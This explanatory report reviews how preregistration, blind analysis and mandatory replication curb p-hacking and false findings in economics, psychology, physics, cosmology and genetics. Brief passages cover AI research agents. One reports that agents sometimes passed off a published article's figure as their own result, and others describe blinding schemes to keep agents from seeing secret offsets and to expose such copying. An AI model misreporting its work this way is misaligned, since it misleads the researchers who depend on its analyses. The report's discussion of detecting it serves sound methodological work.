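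Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from all 314 articles on randomized trials that they found in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. They counted a trial as preregistered if its authors had registered it before it ended, and 83 articles qualified.

Preregistration by itself made no visible difference. Among the 3,870 statistics with z between 1.46 and 2.46, those from preregistered trials were only two percentage points less likely to be significant at the 5% level, a gap well within chance (p = 0.449). A detailed plan did seem to matter. Among preregistered trials, these borderline results were about 10 percentage points less likely to be significant if the trial had such a plan. There was no such difference at the 10% significance level.

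Brodeur and colleagues also used the shape of the distribution to estimate how much more likely a significant result was to be published than a null one.

| Trials | Articles | Relative chance of publication for a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 231 | 1.67 |
| Preregistered | 83 | 1.65 |
| Preregistered without a plan | 39 | 2.09 |
| Preregistered with a plan | 44 | 1.38 |

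A bare registration can restrict very little, but vagueness does not seem to be the main reason that bare registrations fail to reduce p-hacking. One team might register only "health outcomes", while another might register "incidence of cardiac arrest". About a third of the estimates in the preregistered articles concerned outcomes that the registration did not mention, and in eight articles none of the outcomes matched. If vagueness were the main problem, one would expect less bunching at the 5% level among specific registrations than among vague ones, but Brodeur and colleagues found no clear difference.

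The table contains another difficulty. Trials registered without a plan look worse than trials that nobody preregistered, and filling in a short form can hardly make a researcher p-hack more. The trials with plans also did not have significantly less bunching than the unregistered ones. So at least part of the contrast may come from the kind of researcher who registers without a plan, such as someone who registers only because a journal demands it. (The AEA's own journals have required registration for field experiments since January 2018.)

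Brodeur and colleagues ask readers to treat their whole study as exploratory. They added the analysis of plans after other researchers suggested it, and they could not prove that they posted their own plan for the rest of the study before running any analysis. They also found that p-hacking in these trials was fairly mild to begin with. An earlier study used the same method and put the relative chance of publication at 4.72 for economics papers that use instrumental variables, a technique for estimating causal effects without an experiment. Plans might help more with such papers, but few of the researchers who write them prepare plans.

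### What became of the registered hypotheses

A detailed plan can still leave important choices open. For *Pre-analysis plans*, Ofosu and Posner (2021) read 195 plans that researchers in economics and political science had registered between 2011 and 2016. They checked for a clear hypothesis, variables defined tightly enough to prevent later adjustment, and an exact statistical model. They judged that the plans were not comprehensive enough to serve their purpose. They also compared 93 of the plans with the resulting papers, but could do this only for projects that had produced a public paper.

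*Beyond Publication Bias* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, 2026) started from the register instead, so it could include studies that never produced a paper. It broke down 317 studies registered with the AEA between 2015 and 2017 into 5,057 hypotheses and looked for the result of each one. Eight to nine years after registration, only 42% of the hypotheses had a public result, and 64% of those results were null.

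| Studies | Number | Hypotheses with a public result | Null share of those results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 317 | 42% | 64% |
| With a pre-analysis plan | 127 | 44% | 67% |
| Working paper only | 98 | 52% | 67% |
| Published outside the top five journals | 125 | 56% | 66% |
| Published in a top-five journal | 31 | 41% | 51% |

Attaching a plan made little difference to how much researchers reported. Papers in the top five journals reported fewer of their registered hypotheses than other papers did, and fewer of their results were null. Selection by authors or editors would produce this pattern, but 31 studies are too few to be confident about it.

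The team ran an experiment to recover missing null results, which are otherwise hard to count. They left one group of authors alone and emailed a second group a blank form for reporting results. A third group received a form already filled in with the results the team had found, and a fourth received the completed form plus an offer of $1,500 or 30 hours of a research assistant's time. The blank form had no significant effect on the share of hypotheses with a public result. The completed form raised that share by about six percentage points, and adding the offer did not raise it further. Six teams used the assistants, and none took the money.

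The newly available results were null about as often as the earlier ones (68% against 64%), so Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues think researchers were not mainly hiding null results. This evidence is useful, but it comes from the 27 studies whose authors supplied results, and authors with something to hide would be less likely to reply. The 58% of hypotheses without a result also overstates how much is missing, because more than half of the 221 newly available results were already public but so hard to find that the team had missed them.

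Many of the remaining results were missing for practical reasons. Authors gave reasons for 653 missing results. For about half of these, the programme had failed, had never started or had produced no data on the outcome. For another fifth, the authors had the data but had not finished the analysis. The authors gave these explanations years later and may have left out less flattering ones. Still, results in economics often seem to be missing because a project went wrong rather than because someone disliked the findings.

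Together with Brodeur and colleagues' figures, this suggests that economics researchers leave many of their registered hypotheses out of their published papers and add outcomes they didn't register. The added outcomes are more worrying for p-hacking, because researchers can choose them after seeing the data.

### Checking papers against plans

Reviewers could catch these departures, but few try. *RegCheck* (2026), which describes an AI tool for comparing registrations with papers, suggests that reviewers avoid the comparison because it is laborious. For the same reason, some authors may not know that they have departed from their own plan.

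An experiment with economists supports the idea that many departures from preregistered plans are mistakes. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Pörtner reports that 146 teams estimated the same causal effect under different restrictions. Requiring everyone to use one research design made their answers agree less, partly because some teams did not follow it correctly. Agreement improved when the organisers also restricted how teams cleaned and prepared the data. A plan that specifies the statistical model but not the data cleaning may therefore constrain the analysis less than its author expects.

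Language models could make it cheap enough to check every paper against its pre-analysis plan. *The Utility of AI Tools in Auditing Adherence to Pre-Analysis Plans* (Clemens and Mahajan, 2026) examines this use of AI in economics. AI systems have improved very quickly at a related task, detecting errors in papers that evaluate policies. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026), the first reasoning models found about 30% of errors. Eighteen months later, in July 2026, Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in a test where each paper had one error.

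Checking a paper against its plan is a different task, because the fault may not be visible in the paper. An analysis can be correct and clearly described but differ from the one its authors promised. A detection rate also doesn't measure false alarms, which would matter a great deal to an author accused of breaking a plan.

Vague plans limit even a capable checker. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues interpreted registered hypotheses without AI, then asked the authors whether those interpretations were correct. The authors agreed for 82% of the 620 hypotheses on which they gave an answer. If careful human readers misunderstand almost one registered hypothesis in five, software cannot determine with certainty whether a paper tested what was registered. Asking authors to resolve the ambiguity after the results are in would give them back the freedom that the plan was meant to remove. A checker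 would be more useful at registration, when it could prompt the researcher to specify which health outcomes they mean.

### The dispute of October 2026

The psychologist Luke Conway cited the comparison of 193 pairs of studies in an essay where he questioned whether psychology needs preregistration at all and invited defenders to send better evidence. In a reply on 20 October 2026, *I've Read the Evidence People Sent Me In Favor of Preregistration*, Conway (2026) accepted that preregistration can serve a small but important function, but was not persuaded that it should be central to psychology.

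Data Colada, a blog by Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, has called preregistration "the best and possibly only solution to p-hacking".

Part of the disagreement is about how serious the problems were before preregistration. Conway argues that defenders have exaggerated psychology's replication problems, and that without a crisis preregistration has little to fix. In a 2024 paper that defenders sent to Conway, Lakens and colleagues agree that the size of the bias matters to whether widespread preregistration is justified. Scheel and colleagues' 96% is hard to explain unless the bias in published psychology is large. But that figure doesn't show how many of the published claims are false, and the bias looks much smaller for randomized trials in economics.

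Conway also objects that the defenders' main evidence, a fall in positive results, uses the wrong measure of good science. The objection has some merit, because such a fall is an improvement only if the lost results were false. But it also applies to the comparison Conway relies on, which counted positive results too and could have missed a fall in false ones.

The weight given to a preregistered study should depend on whether its plan was detailed and whether anyone compared the plan with the article. Conway was reacting to a critic who had set aside hundreds of older experiments on cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs) in favour of one failed preregistered replication. Claesen and colleagues' findings support Conway, because a preregistration label does not guarantee that the authors followed the plan. Going by the number of studies is no safer, though, because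 null results may be missing. The evidence is better for Registered Reports, where reviewers have to compare the plan with the article, than for preregistration in general.

### Who chooses to preregister

Nearly all of this evidence compares researchers who chose to preregister with researchers who did not. Those who preregister are still a minority. *How effective is AI for evaluating open science practices?* (Lee, 2026) cites surveys of published articles in which the share with a preregistration rose from about 3% in 2014–2017 to about 13% in 2022.

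Economics trials with detailed plans may show less p-hacking partly because careful researchers are more willing to write plans and would p-hack less even without them. Brodeur and colleagues did not find that economists at leading universities were more likely to preregister, and among economists who preregistered, graduates of leading universities were less likely to attach a plan. These findings are only weak evidence against that explanation, because prestige is a poor measure of how careful a researcher is and no good measure exists.

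With Registered Reports, which hypotheses are tested may matter more than which researchers test them. Researchers have more reason to want a journal to commit to publication in advance when they expect a null result than when they are confident of a positive one. If tests in Registered Reports have 90% power, a success rate of 44% implies that about 46% of the hypotheses were true. Ordinary articles might test safer hypotheses, perhaps 70% of them true, and honest reporting would then give a success rate of about 65%. Under these assumptions, riskier hypotheses would explain 21 of the 52 percentage points between the two kinds of article, and p-hacking and missing null results would have to explain the rest.

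Brodeur and colleagues warn that plans might lose their benefit if they were compulsory. Researchers who write a plan only because they have to may write one that permits any analysis.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A funder could settle much of this by assigning preregistration at random. It would recruit researchers about to start a study and ask each to deposit one main hypothesis under seal. It would then assign them to one of four groups. Depositing the hypothesis first would prevent anyone from picking a safer or riskier one to suit their group.

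| Group | What the researchers do |
|---|---|
| No plan | Analyse and publish as usual |
| Unchecked plan | Preregister a detailed plan that nobody compares with the article |
| Checked plan | Preregister a detailed plan, which a reviewer compares with the article |
| Registered Report | Receive a journal's acceptance before collecting data |

Every team would have to hand over its main result, published or not. An independent laboratory would then repeat each study that claimed a positive result, using a large new sample and an analysis fixed in advance.

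If careful researchers and risky hypotheses explain the existing differences, all four groups should have about the same share of claims that fail to replicate. If plans work only when someone enforces them, the group with unchecked plans should do no better than the group with none. If Registered Reports mainly help publish null results that would otherwise go unpublished, they should differ from the other groups in what gets published but not in the results that teams hand over.

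The sealed hypotheses are the weak point, because people who have written down a hypothesis may feel bound by it, and the group with no plan would then p-hack less than usual. Keeping a plan secret is easy, though. For the follow-up experiment in *Pre-registration, Reporting Guidelines and Publication Patterns in Economics*, Hoces de la Guardia (2024) registered the plan with the AEA but kept it under embargo, because the economists taking part could otherwise have looked it up.

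Such an experiment would also be expensive. It would need about 120 positive claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 15% in the share that fail to replicate, and someone would have to try to replicate every claim. The AEA could run a cheaper version by requiring a pre-analysis plan from a random half of the trials on its register. That would show whether compulsory plans reduce bunching, but not whether the remaining findings are true.

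The full experiment is much easier to run with AI agents. Some agents would be free to search the data and report as they liked, and others would have to file a plan before the data holder gave them access. The experimenter would decide which copies of an agent had to file a plan, so a difference between the groups couldn't come from careful agents choosing to file one. On simulated data, the experimenter would also know which effects are real without having to repeat any studies.

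## Does hiding the result from analysts work in physics and cosmology?

Psychologists and economists mostly try to prevent p-hacking by writing their analysis plans in advance. Many physicists instead use blind analysis, in which analysts work with the data but cannot see the result until they have fixed every analysis choice. This lets them respond to surprises in the data without being able to steer the analysis towards a particular result. The psychologist MacCoun and the physicist Perlmutter (2015) called for other sciences to use blind analysis more widely.

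### Stopping when the answer looks right

Every precise measurement needs corrections, and nobody can be sure they have found them all. A team checks its equipment and calculations again when a result disagrees with the accepted value, but is more likely to publish when it agrees, even though mistakes may remain.

The physicist Richard Feynman thought that expectations had biased measurements of the electron's charge after Robert Millikan got a value slightly too low. He said in a speech that later values rose in steps because researchers looked harder for reasons to doubt a number well above Millikan's than one closer to it. He gave no figures.

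Klein and Roodman (2005), in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, plotted measured values of the speed of light over time. Four measurements between 1930 and 1940 used different techniques and agreed with one another, but were about 17 kilometres per second too low. A 1957 review suggested that investigators had searched for errors until their results were close to the accepted value, and then stopped.

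Klein and Roodman also examined more than 80 measurements of four quantities in particle physics, such as the neutron lifetime, and found that the measurements were closer to the averages accepted when each was made than to the modern values. They used χ², the sum of the squared distances between the measurements and a reference value, with each distance in units of the measurement's stated uncertainty. If the reference value and the uncertainties are right, χ² should be close to the number of measurements. It was 131 around the averages accepted at the time and 250 around the modern values. But Klein and Roodman did not find the effect striking, and they had picked the four quantities themselves. Techniques that shared an undiscovered flaw could also have produced it.

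Small biases in data selection can also create a false discovery. In one of their examples, 2,500 background events go through ten selection rules that should each keep 90%. About 872 should remain, give or take 30. If the analysts tune each rule to keep 1% more events in the region where they hope to see a signal, about 963 remain, an excess of three standard deviations.

### A region nobody may look at

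In 1932 Frank Dunnington published a measurement of the electron's charge-to-mass ratio. He had asked his machinist to build an angle of roughly 340° into the apparatus without telling him the exact figure. He could not calculate the ratio without that figure, and he finished the rest of the analysis before learning it.

Modern blind analysis began around 1990 with E791, an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Its team was looking for a decay that the standard theory did not allow, in which a kaon, a short-lived particle, turns into a muon and an electron. Such a pair would have a known combined mass and almost no sideways momentum. The team hid all events in a box around those values and used the events outside it to choose the selection rules. When they opened the box it was empty, so they published an upper limit on how often the decay happens. In searches like this a single event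 can matter a great deal, and an analyst who can see it can usually find something unusual about it to justify throwing it out.

The method requires physicists to know where the signal would appear and to estimate the background without looking there. A narrow focus can also make them miss a signal. One physicist told Klein and Roodman about a search for a rare pion decay, in which the team concentrated on reducing backgrounds because an earlier limit was about one in a million. Another laboratory then found the decay at about one in 10,000, and the signal turned out to be obvious in the first team's data. Klein and Roodman suggest leaving part of the data open to catch such surprises.

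### A secret clock

When the result is a single precise number, physicists can hide it by adding a secret offset. The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab measured how muons, heavier relatives of the electron, behave in a magnetic field. All kinds of particles affect this behavior, so a disagreement with theory could be a sign of undiscovered ones. An earlier measurement at Brookhaven had differed from theory by about 3.5 standard deviations, so physicists had strong reasons to care whether the new one would agree with theory.

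As the muons circle, their spin direction rotates relative to their direction of travel about 229,100 times a second. A clock with a nominal rate of 40 megahertz (40 million ticks a second) times this rotation. Its actual rate was a secret value between 39.997 and 39.999 megahertz, according to *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026). *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment*, a 2022 progress report, says that only two people, both outside the collaboration, knew the actual rate.

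If the clock runs at 39.998 megahertz but the analysts assume 40, every frequency they calculate is the true one multiplied by 40/39.998. A true frequency of 229,100 hertz then looks like 229,111.5, or 50 parts per million too high. Depending on the secret rate, the error could be from 25 to 75 parts per million. That is far larger than the final result's uncertainty of 0.127 parts per million, so the analysts cannot tell whether they are near the value they expect.

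Five teams analysed the rotation independently, and each had a second offset in its software. *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021) describes how a team chose a phrase, which a program converted into an offset of up to about 24 parts per million. The table shows two imaginary teams that both did the analysis correctly, with figures in parts per million above a reference frequency of 229,100 hertz.

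| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency as distorted by the clock | 50 | 50 |
| Team's secret software offset | +17 | −8 |
| What the team sees | 67 | 42 |
| What it sees after both switch to a common offset of +11 | 61 | 61 |
| After removing the software offset | 50 | 50 |
| After multiplying the frequency by 39.998/40 | 0 | 0 |

At first the teams can't copy each other, because their numbers differ for unknown reasons. With a common offset they can check whether they agree without learning the answer. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (2025) reports that this comparison exposed minor problems in two of seven analyses. The teams fixed them before the final reveal, which changed their results by a few parts per billion. The experiment confirmed the Brookhaven value. (The disagreement with theory has since largely disappeared, because theorists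 revised their prediction.)

Adding a secret offset to a result hides its value, but analysts can still see which way each choice moves it. KTeV, an experiment on a subtle difference between matter and antimatter, therefore multiplied its result by a secret +1 or −1 before adding the offset. Its analysts could see that a correction changed the number, but not whether the actual result had gone up or down. To evaluate all their uncertainties, they had to remove the secret sign before removing the offset.

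### Altered maps of galaxies

Cosmologists compare many measurements to find mistakes, and adding an unrelated offset to each would make them all disagree. They therefore alter the data to look as if it came from a slightly different universe.

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps galaxies using redshift, the stretching of their light, which indicates distance. *Validating the Galaxy and Quasar Catalog-Level Blinding Scheme* (Andrade, Mena-Fernández and colleagues, 2024) explains how DESI hid its first results from analysts. A program drew one pair of dark-energy values at random from a list of 1,000. It used them to convert each redshift into a distance, then used the standard values to convert that distance back into a redshift. Analysing the altered catalogue in the usual way gave the wrong history of cosmic expansion, with errors of up to 3% in the key distance measures.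 The program did not change the galaxies' positions on the sky, which were already known from earlier images.

For its second data release, DESI used the same method with a new random seed. The team removed the blinding in December 2024, after the altered data had passed the validation tests and the analysis was frozen, according to *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025). *Validation of the DESI DR2 Measurements of Baryon Acoustic Oscillations* (2025) reports that the combined precision of these measurements was by then about 0.24%, so a 3% shift could hide differences much larger than the measurement uncertainty.

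The Dark Energy Survey, which measures how matter clumps together, used three layers of blinding for *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026). It rescaled the measured galaxy shapes by a secret factor between 0.9 and 1.1, altered the summary statistics and hid the final cosmological values. The team could remove each layer only after the analysis passed tests chosen in advance.

Several tests failed at the last layer, and the problem involved one of six groups of galaxies sorted by distance. The team reviewed most of its software and ran the blind analysis three times but never found the exact cause. It dropped the group before seeing the result, and found afterward that including the group would not have meaningfully changed the result.

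This is good evidence that analysts can find a serious problem while the result stays hidden, though they could not repair it here. But the tests also showed whether the data fitted the cosmological model, so blinding stopped the team from dropping data to reach a preferred value, but not from dropping data for contradicting the model.

### A fake discovery

The LIGO detectors in the United States and the Virgo detector in Italy look for gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space caused by events such as colliding black holes. Before anyone had detected one directly, a few team members had permission to secretly add fake signals to the data. Everyone else knew that this might happen.

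On 16 September 2010, a strong signal appeared in the LIGO data. The analysts shifted the data from the two LIGO sites in time relative to each other, so that any remaining coincidence had to be noise. They estimated that noise would produce such a strong match once in 40,000 years. But they had searched three mass ranges with two detector combinations, and noise could have produced a false detection in any of those six searches. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) therefore gives a corrected rate of once in about 7,000 years. Physicists call this form of multiplicity the look-elsewhere effect.

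The collaborations wrote a discovery paper and voted unanimously that the evidence was sufficient. On 14 March 2011 they opened an envelope and learned that the signal was fake. According to LIGO's account, the injection software also had two bugs, one of which made the signal seem to come from the wrong part of the sky.

The exercise tested whether the collaborations could recognise a real signal, but one injection is little evidence of how often they would announce a false one. The exercise may have helped mainly by giving everyone a reason to doubt the discovery. In a talk published by LIGO (2017), a member said the exercise had made the collaboration agree for the first time on how much evidence it needed.

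An earlier injection revealed a weakness in rules fixed beforehand when a check for seismic noise rejected the fake signal. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) says the team would probably have pursued the signal anyway and ruled out seismic activity as its cause. That may have been sensible, but analysts are less likely to question a rule when it rejects an uninteresting signal.

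### Changes after the reveal

Analysts sometimes find a mistake only after they have seen the result. Klein and Roodman see no reason to publish a result known to be wrong just because the analysis was blind, but they ask the team to say which changes it made after seeing the result.

A study of galaxy clusters, *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (2020), had stricter written rules. Three internal reviewers had to approve the reveal, and the team promised to publish the result it got immediately afterwards. Any later analysis had to go in a separate section, though the team needed none.

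Other groups from the same survey did make changes. In a 2018 study of alternative cosmological models, also titled *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results*, the analysts found they had used the wrong data file from another experiment. Correcting it barely changed the main estimates but did change a score used to compare models.

*First Cosmology Results using Type Ia Supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey* (2018) describes a larger revision. The team presented a preliminary result, then hid the result again while making several updates. When the team revealed it a second time, the main dark-energy number had risen by 0.024, a little under half of the stated uncertainty. The second blinding gave weaker protection because the team already knew roughly what the answer was.

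### Does blinding change results?

The evidence that blinding changes results is mostly historical, and Klein and Roodman call the evidence of past bias circumstantial. In another of their examples, several measurements of the B meson lifetime agreed very closely. Independent measurements with accurate uncertainties would agree that closely less than 2% of the time. This suggests bias, but overstated uncertainties could also explain it.

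A blind measurement can also confirm an earlier one. For its second measurement of neutrinos from the Sun, the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada secretly added some events to the data and removed 20–40% of the total. The result was 4.90 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second, compared with 5.09 million the first time, a difference well within the uncertainties.

A direct test of blinding would give the same data to blinded and unblinded teams and compare their answers. None of the collaborations described here did this, so their results cannot show how much bias blinding removed. The case for blinding rests more on how little it slows the work. In Klein and Roodman's examples, the only delay came from analysts checking more carefully before the result was revealed.

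### Mistakes that blinding leaves in place

In September 2011 the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos sent 730 kilometres from CERN to a laboratory in Italy had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The team had analysed the data blind, using outdated timing corrections. The blind analysis gave an early arrival of 1,048.5 nanoseconds, which the proper corrections reduced by 987.8 to 60.7.

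The neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light mainly because a badly connected optical fibre delayed a timing signal. The effect disappeared once the team corrected this and a smaller clock fault. Blinding could not have helped, because the fault was in the equipment and affected every analysis equally. People kept looking for a mistake because the answer was surprising, but searching for mistakes only when answers are surprising biases results.

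Blinding doesn't remove the look-elsewhere effect either. In December 2015 ATLAS and CMS, two experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, reported more pairs of photons than expected with a combined mass near 750 gigaelectronvolts. At that mass alone, the ATLAS excess was 3.6 standard deviations, which chance would produce about once in 6,300 tries. But ATLAS had searched a wide range of masses, and an excess at any of them would have attracted attention. Correcting for this, as if ATLAS had run over 140 independent tests, reduced the excess to 2.0 standard deviations, which chance would produce about once in 44 tries.

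CMS had a weaker excess, 2.6 standard deviations before correcting for the range of masses searched and about 1.2 after. The two experiments' corrections did not account for all the other searches they were running. The agreement between the experiments made the signal more persuasive, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers about it. By August 2016 both experiments had much more data, and the excess had disappeared.

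Klein and Roodman warned that a hidden box is hard to use in searches for new particles, because nobody knows which mass to hide. They recommended instead developing the analysis on one part of the data and applying it to the rest.

### Blinding an AI agent

Hiding the result suits an AI agent that estimates one drug's effect because, much as in the Muon g−2 experiment, it is clear which number to hide. Withholding data works better for an agent that looks for anything interesting in a survey, since its task is more like a search for new particles.

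Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* recommends blinding to psychologists and notes that the method requires at least two parties, one to alter the data and one to analyse them. Large collaborations can easily separate these roles. An AI-run study can too, if the data holder alters the data before the agent receives them. The holder should also limit how often it reveals a result, as it would with a holdout set.

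Keeping the secret is harder. The Muon g−2 software always turns the same phrase into the same offset, so the blinding works only if analysts don't look the number up. An agent with access to that code might print the offset while debugging, so someone outside should hold it, as with the clock rate. The agent also must not have the original data, which rules out blinding for most public datasets. The Dark Energy Survey had a similar problem in *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 Results* (2025), a later study of galaxy clusters, because an earlier analysis had already revealed the data. The team could only shift the final estimates before saving them.

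The method of hiding the result also has to suit the bias it guards against. Physicists often worry about drifting towards an accepted value, and a secret offset prevents that. But an agent under pressure to find a large benefit could still pick whichever analysis gives the highest number, because adding the same constant to every estimate does not change their order. The data holder would also need to hide whether the estimates' sign has been flipped, as in KTeV, so that the highest number might be the smallest benefit.

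An offset in the data could also expose copying. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues found that agents given a published article sometimes reported its number as their own result. If the holder had secretly added 5 to every outcome in the treated group, an estimate of the treatment effect computed from the data would come out 5 too high, and the holder would subtract 5 to correct it. If an agent had copied the published figure instead, that subtraction would leave its answer 5 too low.

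## Does required independent replication work in genetics?

Physicists can hide a result from themselves when they know in advance which number matters. Geneticists searching for the causes of a disease don't know where in the genome to look, so their main safeguard is to test each finding again in different people. They adopted this rule after years of findings that failed to replicate.

### Candidate genes

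Reading DNA used to be expensive, so researchers picked candidate genes, whose known function suggested a role in a disease. They tested a few variants of each gene, often in a few hundred people, and usually counted a result with p < 0.05 as a discovery. *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (Hirschhorn et al., 2002) examined 166 reported links between a variant and a disease, each tested in at least three studies. Only six replicated consistently. According to *Genetics in psychiatry*, this meant that at least 75% of the follow-up studies were positive.

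Well over half of the other 160 links were found again in at least one follow-up study. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this. If a link doesn't exist and each follow-up has a 5% false-positive rate, it takes 14 follow-ups to make at least one false success more likely than not. Some of the links were probably real but weak, since a later analysis that pooled the follow-up studies of 25 links supported eight of them.

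Other links between genes and disease appeared to replicate because researchers defined replication loosely. A second team would test different variants in the same gene and claim success if any of them reached p < 0.05, a practice that *Replication in Genome-Wide Association Studies* (Kraft, Zeggini and Ioannidis, 2009) calls "moving the goalposts". With ten independent variants, the chance of at least one reaching that threshold is about 40% even if none has an effect. Researchers linked the gene DTNBP1 to schizophrenia in Irish families, and later studies elsewhere in Europe reported confirming the link, but the studies disagreed about which variants raised the risk.

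By 2013, researchers had tested almost 200 genes for a link with depression, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*. Pooled analyses covered 26 of these genes, and seven looked significant. Researchers later ran a preregistered analysis of the 18 most studied genes in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. As a set, these genes had no stronger link with depression than other genes did. Of the 16 variants tested individually, one had a tiny effect on one measure of depression.

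Crude diagnoses in large datasets, which defenders of candidate genes had blamed for such failures, probably don't explain this one. The large study would almost certainly have detected any effect big enough to be found in a study of 1,000 people, even if half of its diagnoses had been assigned at random.

### A million tests

In a genome-wide association study, researchers search across the genome for links to a trait without first guessing which gene matters. They read each participant's DNA at hundreds of thousands of positions where people commonly differ by a single letter. A person carries zero, one or two copies of a given letter at each position. At every position, the researchers test whether a trait such as blood pressure rises or falls with the number of copies.

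Neighbouring variants tend to pass from parent to child together, so tests on them largely repeat one another. *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* uses an estimate from HapMap, a project that catalogued common variants. In people of European descent, testing all the common variants in a stretch of 500,000 letters is equivalent to 150 independent tests. The genome has about 3,000 million letters, or 6,000 such stretches, which gives

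6,000 × 150 = 900,000

independent tests. Geneticists round this up to a million, and the Bonferroni correction then sets the threshold at 0.05/1,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸.

In *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008) reached a similar figure, 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, by repeatedly shuffling real British data. Studies of populations with more genetic diversity, such as those of African ancestry, need a stricter threshold.

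The threshold does not depend on how many tests researchers report running. Measuring additional common variants mostly adds near-duplicates of the million tests the threshold already accounts for.

### The 2007 criteria

In *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations* (2007), a working group of the US National Cancer Institute and National Human Genome Research Institute set out what should count as a replication. The second study should preferably use an independent dataset, because splitting one strong study in two can leave two inconclusive ones. It should measure the same trait in a similar population and be large enough to distinguish the claimed effect from no effect. It should find an effect of similar size, in the same direction, for the same variant or one that almost always accompanies it.

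The working group also wanted an analysis of both studies combined to give a smaller p-value than the first study alone, where possible. A second study can be significant by itself and still fail this test. Suppose the first study has a z-statistic of 5.5 (p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁸) and an equally large second study has one of 2.0 (p = 0.046). The combined z-statistic is (5.5 + 2.0)/√2 = 5.3, or p = 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is weaker evidence than the first study alone.

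Kraft and colleagues reported in 2009 that many leading journals would not publish a genetic link without evidence of replication. The working group had been more lenient, accepting an unreplicated first report if the authors called it preliminary and released all their results. It also allowed exceptions for rare diseases and for cases where repeating the study would be unethical.

### The winner's curse

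A real effect can fail to replicate because the first study exaggerated it. Suppose a variant raises blood pressure by 0.40 units, and a study estimates this with a standard error of 0.10. To reach the significance threshold of p < 5 × 10⁻⁸, the estimate has to be at least 0.545, which is 5.45 standard errors from zero. The study can therefore discover the variant only by overestimating its effect by more than a third. This happens about 7% of the time, and the estimates that reach the threshold average 0.59. Geneticists call this exaggeration the winner's curse.

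Suppose a second team studies a quarter as many people, which doubles the standard error to 0.20. The team would have an 84% chance of getting p < 0.05 in the right direction if the effect really were 0.59, but only a 52% chance with the true effect of 0.40. A team that plans its sample size around the published estimate would need more than twice as many people as it calculates.

### How often findings replicate

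Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, looked for every genome-wide study of a measurable trait, such as height, that had tried to replicate its findings. They found 332 papers, of which 100 gave enough information to analyse. If the original estimates were accurate, 91% of the findings should have replicated at p < 0.05, but only 48% did. Correcting for the winner's curse lowered the expected rate to 54%.

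The rest of the gap disappeared in the 39 papers that reported the sample size for each variant and used people of similar ancestry in both stages. Palmer and Pe'er predicted 458 replications in those papers and counted 457. Some of the papers' 707 findings could still be false despite the close match, because the correction shrinks borderline estimates towards zero, where a tiny effect and no effect give similar predictions. *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association studies* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) found that the winner's curse often does not fully explain failures to replicate.

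Large biobanks have since allowed a harder test. In *Reproducibility in the UK biobank of genome-wide significant signals*, O'Sullivan and Ioannidis (2021) took variants that had passed the significance threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ in earlier studies and checked whether they passed it again in UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on half a million people.

| Findings | What counted as replication | Share replicated |
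|---|---|---|
| Links with three or more studies, reviewed in 2002 | Positive in at least 75% of follow-ups | 6 of 166 (4%) |
| Genome-wide studies, 100 papers | p < 0.05 in the second sample | 793 of 1,652 (48%) |
| The 39 well-reported papers among them | p < 0.05 in the second sample | 457 of 707 (65%) |
| Earlier genome-wide findings, retested in UK Biobank | p < 5 × 10⁻⁸ again, in the same direction | 5,343 of 6,289 (85%) |

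The rows use different criteria, and the last one probably counts many neighbouring variants that reflect a single effect. Even so, the improvement since the candidate-gene years is very large. Marigorta, Rodríguez and colleagues call it unprecedented in the genetics of complex traits in *Replicability and prediction*.

Replication was much less common for asthma (56%) and eczema (53%) than for the other seven traits, where it ranged from 89% to 99%. O'Sullivan and Ioannidis suggest that health records define diseases inconsistently, and that UK Biobank may still have had too few cases to confirm weak effects.

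A failed replication can also be weak evidence against a finding. The researchers who tested the depression genes also retested the 16 leading variants from a genome-wide study of depression, and only three replicated. But the effects were so small that the researchers expected only two to seven to replicate even if all 16 were real. *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?* (Liu, Papasian and colleagues, 2008) warns against always expecting true variants to replicate. If three follow-ups of a true variant each have 80% power, all three will succeed only 51% of the time.

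### Which part of the system did the work?

The strict threshold, larger samples, second cohorts and wider sharing of results all spread within a few years, so we can't separate their effects by timing. Arithmetic suggests the threshold did the most to prevent chance findings. Suppose 10 of a million independent variants affect a trait. At p < 0.05, a study would produce about 50,000 false positives. Requiring p < 0.05 in a second cohort, in the same direction, would still leave about 1,250. At 5 × 10⁻⁸, a single cohort would produce 0.05 false positives on average. If the study had 50% power, it would also find five of the real variants, so about 1% of its discoveries would be false.

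O'Sullivan and Ioannidis's results fit this. Of the variants that only just passed the threshold in the earlier study, 72% replicated, compared with 94% of those with p below 5 × 10⁻¹¹. When they used a looser threshold in both datasets, the replication rate fell for every trait.

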